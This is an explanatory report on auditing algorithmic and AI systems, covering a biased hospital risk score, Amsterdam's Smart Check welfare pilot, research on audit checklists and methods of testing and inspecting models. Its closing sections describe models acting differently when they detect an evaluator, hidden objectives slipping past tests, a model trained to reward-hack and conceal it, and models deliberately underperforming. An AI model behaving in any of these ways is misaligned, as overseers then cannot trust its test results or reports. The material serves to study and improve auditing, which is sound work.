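The software selects patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to people with complicated illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

The large academic hospital that supplied the data automatically marked patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors background information and asked the doctors to consider the programme.

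An auditor could ask what the software's actual target was and learn that it was cost. To measure the consequences, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues needed the software's scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and the patients' medical records, including diagnoses and laboratory results. They had all of this for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis.

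They ran both the ordinary accuracy test, on cost, and the purpose test, on health.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs were nearly the same for Black and white patients, so the software passed the ordinary test. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients. Drawing on earlier medical studies, the researchers estimated that the gap in blood pressure at the same score implied a 7.6 per cent difference in the risk of death, and that the gap in blood sugar implied a 30 per cent difference.

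In the claims data, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, and to worse relations between Black patients and their doctors.

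The team ran a simulation to see how many places in the programme were affected. They compared White patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient whenever that patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

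No hospital could have achieved 46.5 per cent by buying a better algorithm, though, because the simulation used the illnesses patients had in the year being predicted. Nobody has that information when filling the places. Another experiment gives a fairer guide to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest, changing only the target each model was trained to predict. The table describes the patients in each model's top 3 per cent.

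| Target used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The patients selected by the new model accounted for less of the hospital's spending and more of the illness among its patients, though neither difference was large. A developer who compared the three models only on overall performance might have thought the choice between them was a minor technical matter.

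The researchers also found that doctors corrected little of the software's error, even though they made most of the enrolment decisions and could look beyond the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9 per cent.

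Predicting cost is reasonable because care management programmes exist partly to save money, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues argue that care management does not reduce costs overall. It mostly prevents sudden deterioration, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable emergencies, or illness itself, would be a better target than total cost even for a hospital that cares about its budget.

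The researchers showed that the software passed over sicker patients, but they did not show how much those patients would have gained from extra help. They worked within the hospitals' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. The manufacturer found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and changed nothing else in the software. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The experiment used stored data, and the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

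On 25 October 2019, the day the article appeared in the printed journal, New York's financial services superintendent and its health commissioner wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group about Impact Pro, an algorithm developed by the group's Optum business. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports that they called on the company to show that the product was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their view that discriminatory results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

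Obermeyer and colleagues report in the *Playbook* that by 2021 they had replicated the finding in other settings with other partners. The fault was therefore not limited to one product.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The hospital software had been in use for years before anyone compared its target with its purpose. Amsterdam tried to ask such questions before launching its system. It had good reason to, since Dutch officials had earlier used a risk-profiling algorithm in a campaign against childcare benefit fraud that wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

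Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen applications for welfare benefits. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, cites a city adviser's figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted an algorithm that would send fewer applicants to investigators, a higher share of whom had applied wrongly. It also wanted the algorithm to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform caseworkers. It projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

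Few purpose statements are that specific, and the safeguards were thorough too. The developers chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to individual inputs. They limited it to 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists impact assessments covering data protection, human rights and AI, and training to stop staff from trusting the output too readily. It also mentions a framework from the "General Court of Auditors", probably a machine translation of the Netherlands Court of Audit's name.

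The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. It asked, in one member's words, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Its feedback persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 the Council called for the experiment to end. It wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate.

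The model's prediction target also had a weakness. Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that obtained the model. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and admitted that staff had applied the label subjectively. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect foreign applicants, the model could learn the same bias. The past cases also differed from the people the model would score. More than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of beneficiaries.

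### Four ways to count a wrongful flag

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

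The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The city needed to know this to judge whether Smart Check would be an improvement, and comparing the software with a perfectly fair process would not have revealed it.

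As in the dispute over COMPAS, the verdict depends on what the auditor counts. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
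| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantages non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but on the last, flags on Dutch applicants are more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's members who are wrongly flagged, because it reasoned that an unjustified investigation is a burden that should not fall more heavily on one group than another.

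No choice could satisfy everyone, because narrowing one gap between the groups would widen another. Out of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged about 53, 35 of them rightly and 18 wrongly. If the city cut the wrongful flags to 13.7, the Dutch figure, and changed nothing else, the model would flag about 49. Of those flags, 28 per cent would be mistaken, against almost 40 per cent for Dutch applicants. That gap would nearly double, from about 6 percentage points to 12. Lighthouse Reports explains that such trade-offs are unavoidable if the groups really differ in how many applications deserve investigation.

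All the measures that count mistakes are calculated as if an expert's judgement of what deserved investigation were always correct. If that judgement was harsher on foreign applicants, some flags counted as correct were wrong, and the model was more biased than the table shows. In the purpose test's terms, the city had compared groups on the actual target and knew less about the ideal target, which was whether the applicant was entitled to the money.

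The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to people of Western nationality and less to people of non-Western nationality. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between a foreign background and suspicion. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened.

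### The pilot, and whether the questions worked

Smart Check screened every incoming application from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July, according to the city's register. This time a flag had consequences. The bias returned in a new form, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly rose, although the system was meant to reduce it, and the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. In late November the city announced it would shelve the project.

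Lighthouse Reports attributes part of this to a threshold set too low, as one might expect with a model trained on cases in which more than half of the applications deserved investigation. The city could have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The pilot's design added to the difficulty because the model fully replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city had no human decisions from the same weeks to compare with the model's.

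The questions arguably failed. The city consulted experts, completed its assessments and tested for bias, but still put real applicants through a system that did not work. The approvals came before anyone had seen the system in use, and could not show how it would perform. The city's own figures clearly showed that the training cases differed from ordinary applicants, so a routine question about the training data could have led the city to check the threshold before the pilot.

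But the city did ask the most important questions, and it acted on the answers. It had said in advance that it wanted fewer investigations, more of them justified, and no unfair burden on any group. It ran the system for a few months, compared the results with those aims and stopped. The team knew that it would have to cancel the project if it could not correct the bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city had set out to "see if it was going to work" and had not assumed that it must. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

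Smart Check is therefore better evidence for asking what happened after launch, and what would end the system's use, than for impact assessments. The register entry shows the danger of relying on documents alone. The city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after shelving the project. The entry lists the algorithm as out of use, but it still includes the claims that the model judges applications better than staff do and that fewer people face needless investigation. An auditor who read only that page would conclude that Smart Check had worked.

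The pilot could not settle the Participation Council's objection. Even a perfectly accurate model would have scored about 97 honest applicants for every 3 fraudulent ones, and the Council thought that wrong in itself. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, also believed the problems were too fundamental to fix. The city had let the Council and de Zwart help improve the design, but went ahead when they said it should not build the system at all.

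### What public auditors asked

Amsterdam probably used a framework from the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the office's auditors concluded that more complex automation needs better scrutiny than ministers were giving it. They drew up a list of audit questions and tried it out. According to a summary selected by the EUROSAI IT Working Group, which brings together European public auditors, the framework links each question to a risk. The seriousness of the risk depends partly on the technique, the source of the data, and how much the algorithm affects citizens.

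A year later the auditors used the framework on nine government algorithms, chosen through a risk analysis. These ranged from tools that help staff address traffic fines correctly to systems that make some decisions automatically. Only three passed, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). An explanatory video for the court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) lists the main dangers as discrimination, insecure data and people not getting what they are entitled to.

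The risk that people miss what they are entitled to comes closest to a failure of purpose. Any government system needs security, whatever its purpose. The address tool's purpose is to get a fine to the right person, and its target is that person's address. These nearly coincide, so good data and good security cover most of what can go wrong. The target and the purpose can differ far more in a system that helps decide who receives a benefit. Six failures out of nine is a serious finding about how the government managed its algorithms, but it does not show how many of the nine were doing the wrong job.

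The auditors also looked at the effects of switching a system off. The Social Insurance Bank, which runs several Dutch benefit schemes, had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Human replacements can have faults too, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers.

A later audit suggests that many systems had not had even basic checks. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), the audit office counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested. Around half had no proper assessment of their dangers, and only 5 per cent, or about 22 systems, appeared in the official register of algorithms. These figures do not show how many people, if any, the systems failed.

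### Finding the fault and measuring it

In both the hospital and Amsterdam investigations, a simple question pointed to the fault, and investigators needed data to show how large it was.

In Amsterdam, the answer also changed with the data. Everyone who asked about bias was worried about migrants, and the first test found bias against them, but the pilot reversed the result. If the city had relied on the original question and the apparent success of the reweighting, it would have kept watching for bias against migrants instead of the bias that appeared in the pilot.

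In both cases the data belonged to the organisation that used the system. The researchers could not have measured illness without the hospital's records. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual applicants' files, so the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports had to trust those totals. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier results, but the journalists saw no sign of tampering, and the figures largely matched internal reports. Elsewhere in Europe, the journalists had fought for more than a year to obtain similar documents and code.

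## Do checklists help auditors find faults?

The researchers who exposed the hospital software chose their own questions and already knew a lot about health care. Most auditors work from a list someone else wrote, and it isn't obvious that the list helps them. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same material, letting only one group use the list, and counting how many known faults each group finds. Software engineers and accountants have run several such experiments. People with a standard checklist generally did no better than people without one, and some did worse.

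### Reading a software specification

Before programmers write any code, reviewers often read the requirements specification, which sets out what the software has to do. This resembles auditing whether an AI system serves its purpose, because a wrong target is a kind of flawed requirement. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared ways of finding faults in these specifications, with 48 graduate students as reviewers. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies in a follow-up paper with the same main title.

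The reviewers worked in teams of three. Each person had two hours to read a specification alone, and the team then had up to two hours to pool its findings. One specification described a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, and the other described a car's cruise control. The researchers went through the documents themselves and found 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, none of which they had planted.

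All the reviewers received a classification of faults to look for, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. The unaided reviewers got nothing else. The checklist reviewers also got detailed questions taken from several industrial checklists. A typical item on such lists is "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" The remaining reviewers each got a *scenario*, a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. In each team, one member looked for inconsistent types of data, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. The steps included small tasks, such as identifying at least one function that uses a given item.

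The table gives the average share of the known faults that teams found.

| Reviewers and document | Unaided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The checklist teams came last in every row. The gap between them and the unaided teams could be chance among the students, but it was statistically significant among the professionals. On the water-level document, the professionals found about 7 of the 42 faults with the checklist, 10 unaided and 18 with scenarios. Each figure for the professionals comes from only two inspections, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, on each document, both unaided teams found more faults than either checklist team.

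Porter and Votta think a checklist gives every reviewer the same broad task and no method for doing it. Three people with the same list tend to notice and miss the same faults. Teams that used the scenarios found more faults in total, even though the scenarios addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered.

There are reasons to be careful with the scenario result. The researchers devised the scenarios themselves. The specifications were short and mostly in a formal notation that few companies use. The students were taking a course in formal methods, which may be why they outperformed the professionals. Teams that started with scenarios also had to use them for the second document, so that they wouldn't carry the technique over to another method. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that those teams were more able. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated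 Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, ran the comparison independently with the original team's materials. They had difficulty applying the materials, which they attributed to differences in culture and skills, and their results only partly matched the original results.

Porter and Votta also measured the effect of team meetings. The professionals found new faults in their meetings, amounting to 5 per cent of the total. But the team's report omitted faults amounting to 6.7 per cent that at least one of them had written down beforehand. Some reviewers may have forgotten what they had seen, and others may have let colleagues talk them out of reporting it. An audit team would therefore do well to keep each member's original notes.

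### Looking for fraud

Accountants have tested lists of "red flags", or signs that a company may be falsifying its accounts. Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had acted against. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist, arranged under the headings of the professional standard on fraud, and others had none. Some also had a standard audit programme, a ready-made set of procedures. The auditors rated the risk of fraud and planned an audit, and the researchers compared the plans with a benchmark that a panel of experts had approved.

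The auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it, although the company was fraudulent. Auditors who had the standard programme designed audits that were less effective at catching the fraud, and were no more willing to consult a specialist, than auditors who did not have it.

Auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher did not plan better procedures, but they were keener to consult a fraud specialist. If a checklist makes an auditor less worried, the main harm may be that the auditor doesn't consult a specialist who would have recognised the scheme.

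An important limitation of the experiment is that its only case was a fraudulent company. Suppose a checklist makes auditors rate every company's fraud risk two points lower on a ten-point scale. They will look worse than their colleagues when the company is fraudulent and better when it is honest, but they will be no worse at telling one from the other. Researchers would need to include honest companies to show that a checklist damages auditors' ability to distinguish the two. Asare and Wright did show that the checklist, a list of red flags meant to alert auditors to fraud, failed to alert them to a serious one.

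### What a list does to an auditor's judgement

Checklists help auditors remember what to check, as they do for surgical teams, and make coverage more even. But auditors also have to decide when to stop looking and what to conclude from the evidence, and a checklist can interfere with both decisions.

In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding describe several rules that auditors could use to decide when they have enough evidence. They could stop after a fixed number of items, when they no longer learn anything from new items, or when they have everything on a printed or mental list. They could also build a mental model of the client, compare it with other businesses they know, and keep asking questions until nothing in it seems contradictory.

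At the broadband company, an auditor with a mental model might notice that the agent closes more tickets every month while customers keep cancelling their contracts. This mismatch would lead the auditor to ask more questions. White and Harding point out that a list does not respond to peculiar circumstances in this way. An auditor who relies on one finishes when every box has an entry, and has no reason to look at cancellations if nobody thought to include them.

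White and Harding asked experienced auditors to think aloud while identifying the significant risks in a detailed case, to see which rules auditors use in practice. The auditors combined several rules but generally favoured the mental model, and those who relied on it more did better. The researchers also offered a checklist, thinking it might change when the auditors stopped. Most ignored it, and a few used it to review their work at the end.

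The study therefore can't show that a checklist makes auditors stop too soon. It also found that the stopping rule affected how well auditors interpreted evidence, but not the characteristics of the evidence they collected. White and Harding cite earlier work in which different rules led people to collect different amounts of evidence, but the participants were students doing simple tasks. Checklists could plausibly make auditors stop too early, and auditors should guard against this, but there is little evidence that it happens in real audits.

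There is more direct evidence that decision aids can make auditors worse at interpreting evidence. People tend to give less weight to a telling fact when it is mixed with irrelevant ones, which psychologists call the *dilution effect*. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood tested whether a decision aid protects senior auditors from this effect when they assess fraud risk. The aid made the effect stronger, and auditors who received irrelevant information lowered their ratings of the fraud risk more with the aid than without it.

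Dilution may help explain why the auditors in Asare and Wright's experiment were less worried when they had a checklist. A standard list has to suit every client, so many of its items will produce reassuring or irrelevant answers for any one client. The broadband company's auditor might go through 20 questions and find that the agent stores data securely, answers quickly, speaks politely and passes on complaints about bills. The agent fails only the question of whether a closed ticket means a working connection. It gets a high score, 19 out of 20, even though that one failure means it doesn't do its job.

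A completed list may also give an auditor more confidence than it should. White and Harding suggest that a checklist can feel "safer" than an auditor's own rule for stopping, which would be harder to defend if something went wrong. An auditor who misses a fault can at least show the completed official list, but that doesn't help the customers whose connections are still broken.

### Better lists

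Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, think critics draw too broad a conclusion when they read the fraud experiments as evidence that checklists are worse than unaided judgement. Some of the criticism concerns generic lists, which auditors fill in and then interpret however they like. After reviewing research in auditing and other fields, Boritz and Timoshenko recommend tailoring the list to the client and the task, and using a formal rule to combine the answers.

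A formal rule could stop the broadband auditor from letting 19 ticks outweigh the failure. The rule might be that an agent fails, whatever its other results, if its developer scored it on something other than what customers need and nobody has measured the difference. Boritz and Timoshenko, who base their argument on a review of other people's studies, say only that such changes *could* make fraud checklists more effective. Still, their objection weakens any claim that all checklists are harmful, because a poor result with a generic list is weak evidence about a tailored one.

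Asking about goals may help as well. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* describes an experiment in which auditors looked for ways a company's managers might be committing fraud. Some were prompted to connect the red flags, and any surprises in the company's figures, to what the managers were trying to achieve, and they identified more of the relevant risks. The prompt could work by helping auditors see why a red flag matters. For example, recording sales early is more suspicious if the managers get a bonus for reaching a sales target by December.

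This is similar to asking an AI supplier what its system rewards, but a fraud auditor asks what somebody may secretly want, while an audit of purpose checks whether the system delivers what its owner openly wants. The experiment supports the idea that auditors notice more when they connect facts to a goal, but it does not test questions about an AI system's purpose.

*Checklists an alternative approach*, an article on the website of the accountancy body ACCA, proposes a checklist that consists of a model of what the organisation wants to achieve and what it needs to do and use to get there. Internal auditors would compare the organisation's current state with the model. This would make them less likely to stop at the wording of the broadband contract. The article argues for the approach but does not report a trial of it.

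### Getting an AI team to answer

Participants in an experiment usually read the checklist because a researcher has asked them to, but developers with a deadline may not read it. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours in meetings, working sessions and interviews at a technology organisation that wanted to introduce responsible-AI (RAI) reviews. Its governance team had written templates, step-by-step instructions and training modules, but most data scientists ignored the templates.

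Nahar and colleagues describe a data scientist who filled in only the part of a system design template about where the data came from, because she needed it for her own work. She skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment templates retroactively, to show clients that it had complied. An auditor who collected those templates would have found every box filled in but learned little about how the team had made its decisions. The researchers studied only one organisation and had to rely on written notes because it did not allow recording, so they advise caution about applying their findings elsewhere.

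They then tried to get developers more interested. They had a language model write short, surprising stories about severe harms that a developer's own system might cause, and tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had not been enthusiastic about such reviews. Those who read the surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read plainer ones, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm.

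One of the stories describes a wrong target, although Nahar and colleagues do not call it that. A company uses AI to decide which lifts to maintain first, and the system learns to favour the busiest. A disabled employee is the only person who uses the accessible lift, so the system keeps postponing its repairs until the lift breaks down with him inside. Usage was a proxy for need, and it failed for the person who needed his lift most. A developer who would tick "yes" beside "Have you considered accessibility?" may find the story harder to dismiss.

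The experiment compared two kinds of story and had no group that used a checklist or group that was given nothing. It also measured how many harms people could imagine, not how many faults their systems had. It suggests that an auditor could get fuller answers by opening an interview with a concrete failure from a similar system, but it doesn't show that those answers would be more accurate.

*A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* (Shams, Zowghi and Bano, 2025) contains 253 questions on whether an AI system and the people who build it include a diverse range of groups. The researchers wrote 128 questions for the first version and used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to generate 230 for the second. They then merged, rewrote and added questions over several more rounds. They evaluated the questions with 70 AI-generated personas, invented people with various jobs in AI. A persona can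 comment on whether a question seems relevant, but can't use it to find a fault in a real system.

Shams and colleagues also mention a fairness checklist that Madaio and other researchers developed with 48 practitioners. Consulting the people who will use a list is sensible, particularly given how Nahar's data scientists treated their templates, and it may produce a list that people are willing to complete. A researcher would still have to compare people who have the list with people who don't to learn whether it helps them find more faults.

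### Letting a language model fill in the checklist

A language model may seem well suited to completing long checklists because it does not get bored. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) tried this on clinical notes that an AI tool had written from recordings of doctors' appointments. The tool belongs to Abridge, which employs most of the researchers. They had clinicians' written comments and ratings from one to five stars for about 22,000 appointments.

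The researchers gave the comments to a language model in batches and asked it to suggest yes-or-no questions that a good note should pass. They merged duplicates and removed questions that didn't apply to every appointment. Then they tested whether a language model could tell when a note failed each remaining question. They took ten notes that passed the question, had each rewritten so that it should fail, and dropped the question if the model caught fewer than 70 per cent of the failures. The final list had 25 questions about the part of the note that covers diagnosis and treatment. For comparison, a language model wrote ten questions without seeing any comments.

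Zhou and colleagues used 109 pairs of notes in which clinical experts had chosen the note they preferred. The preferred notes scored significantly higher than the others on the 25-question list, but not on the ten-question list. The researchers also deliberately damaged some good notes, for example by deleting sections, repeating sentences or shuffling the text. Every type of damage lowered scores on the longer list, but repeating sentences or shuffling the text did not significantly change scores on the shorter one.

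Questions based on clinicians' complaints worked better than generic ones, which is consistent with Boritz and Timoshenko's advice to tailor a checklist. But the researchers admit that they had no independent record of which notes were wrong. They used language models to write and answer the questions, and judged the results by the company's own ratings. They do not intend the list for use in patient care without a clinician's review.

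How the questions were selected also matters for an audit of purpose. A question stayed on the list only if a model could answer yes or no using the transcript of the appointment and one section of the note. A model can easily answer "Does the section include a clear and concise diagnosis?" this way, but not "Did the note help the next doctor to treat the patient?", which depends on what happened later. The comments also came from clinicians, so a problem that only patients noticed was unlikely to lead to a question.

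The scoring could also hide faults. Zhou and colleagues score a note by the proportion of questions it passes. A note that leaves out the reason for a change of medication but passes the other 24 questions scores 96 per cent, although the omission may be the only thing that matters to the patient. If the questions should carry different weights, the total will be misleading even when a machine answers every question correctly.

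A language model could probably help with some purpose questions by comparing documents. Given the broadband company's business case and contract, it might well detect that the business case promises working connections while the contract rewards closed tickets. But it could not replace the telephone calls that showed how many connections worked. If the supplier used the same kind of model to write the documents, the auditor would also have to watch for answers drafted to satisfy the checker.

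### From code and accounts to AI systems

Porter and Votta's reviewers mostly looked for faults in the text, such as gaps, ambiguities and contradictions. The broadband contract has none of these faults and its target is easy to test, so a reviewer could answer "yes" to a long list of questions about the target's quality without noticing that it rewards the wrong thing. The experiments show how well a checklist helps people find the faults its items describe, but most specification checklists have no item about wrong targets.

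Fraud differs from a wrong target in that somebody is trying to hide it. The supplier of the *Playbook*'s "risk engine" openly advertised what it predicted, so an auditor only needed to know that this mattered. The fraud experiments may be a better guide to audits where the supplier has something to hide.

The effects on judgement are more likely to carry over. In any field, an auditor can lose one bad answer among many good ones, or stop looking at the end of the list. The size of these effects is harder to guess. White and Harding's participants could draw on years of experience to build a mental model of a client, but an auditor examining an AI agent may never have seen one before. Such an auditor needs a list more, but the students who inspected software found no more faults with the checklist than without it, so inexperience alone does not make a checklist useful.

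None of these experiments tested a list of purpose questions on AI systems. Such a test could borrow its design from Porter and Votta. Researchers would prepare files on, say, twelve AI systems, half of which have a known gap between the actual and the ideal target. Some auditors would work unaided, some would use a standard responsible-AI checklist, and some would use purpose questions such as "What decision does this change?" and "What exactly does it predict?" The researchers would count how often each group identified the gap and how often it reported one that didn't exist. They would have to disguise the best-known cases, such as the hospital software, because many auditors would recognise them.

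## What do other audit methods find that questions miss?

An auditor who asks good questions still learns mostly what people know and are willing to say. Nobody at the broadband company knew how many customers were still cut off until someone phoned them, and no employee could have described an aim that the agent had picked up unnoticed in training. Auditors can find such things out by measuring what happened to the people affected, sending the system inputs and reading its outputs, inspecting the model's internals and training data, watching staff use the system, or investigating after something has gone wrong.

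### Measuring what happened

Outcomes analysis, which bank supervisors expect of lenders, is the most direct way to find a wrong target because the auditor measures the ideal target itself. It takes time, and the auditor needs access to the people affected or to records about them. It also doesn't show what caused the outcomes. If 500 of the broadband agent's 1,000 customers have a working connection a week later, some of those lines may have recovered on their own, and some of the other 500 may have had faults that nobody could fix remotely.

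In a field trial, the company would randomly assign each new ticket to either the agent or a human technician. Suppose it does this with 2,000 tickets, and 500 of the agent's 1,000 customers end up with a working connection, compared with 600 of the technicians' 1,000. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 percentage points, so the company can be fairly sure that the agent is worse. But if only 50 customers in each group live on old rural lines, luck could easily produce a gap of up to 20 points among them. Unless the company deliberately includes more of these rural customers, the trial may settle the question for customers in general but reveal almost nothing about the group most likely to suffer when the agent pursues the right goal badly.

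A trial also finds only the harms someone chose to measure. A count of working connections would not reveal the sales department's refusal to renew expensive customers' contracts. A result can go out of date as customers change their behaviour or new kinds of fault appear. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to monitor systems continuously after release. They also want auditors to estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, because the true outcome is often delayed or missing.

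### Testing with chosen inputs

An auditor who cannot wait for outcomes can pose as a customer and write to the agent. If two messages describe the same fault and differ only in the address, any consistent difference in the replies comes from the address. The auditor needs only permission to send messages, and can test situations that haven't come up yet. Testers call this kind of access *black-box* because they see the messages and replies but not how the agent gets from one to the other.

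Test messages work well for finding cases where a system has the right target but performs poorly on it. They are weak at detecting a wrong target, because the broadband agent does well in any test scored on closed tickets. They also can't reveal that the sales department has started using the agent's repair estimates.

The method also relies on the system behaving in the test as it does in use. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, in Scientific American, describes an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave advanced language models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models behaved differently depending on the user, although the effects were small on average. When users seemed to work at AI laboratories, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning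 longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do so, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

A clean result can be much less informative if some AI agents recognise the tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have a hidden objective, and a set of tests detects 90 of them with no false positives. Of the 910 agents that pass, 10 have a hidden objective, or about 1 per cent. If 80 of the 100 instead recognise the tests and behave well throughout, and the tests detect 18 of the other 20, then 982 agents pass and 82 of them have a hidden objective. That is more than 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before any testing.

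Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behavior when it has not detected that it is being observed. The broadband company could do this by reading a random sample of real conversations. Steinhardt objects that such samples do not help an auditor anticipate problems that have not happened yet. Both points seem right, which suggests using real conversations to check whether the test results can be trusted, and tests to explore what customers have not yet tried.

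### Looking inside the model

If a model's answers may conceal something, the auditor can examine the model itself. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* separates these numbers into "features" that tend to be active when the text concerns a particular subject. In *steering*, the auditor adds a fixed pattern to the numbers, such as one associated with honest answers, and observes how the replies change. Both methods require specialist skills and either a copy of the model or the developer's help. An auditor who also has the training data can check what the developer rewarded and which customers were missing from it.

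Researchers usually test these tools with an *auditing game*. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual version, in which researchers train a model to have a secret behaviour and measure whether a tool helps an investigator uncover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its reward system by illegitimate means and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them found it. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

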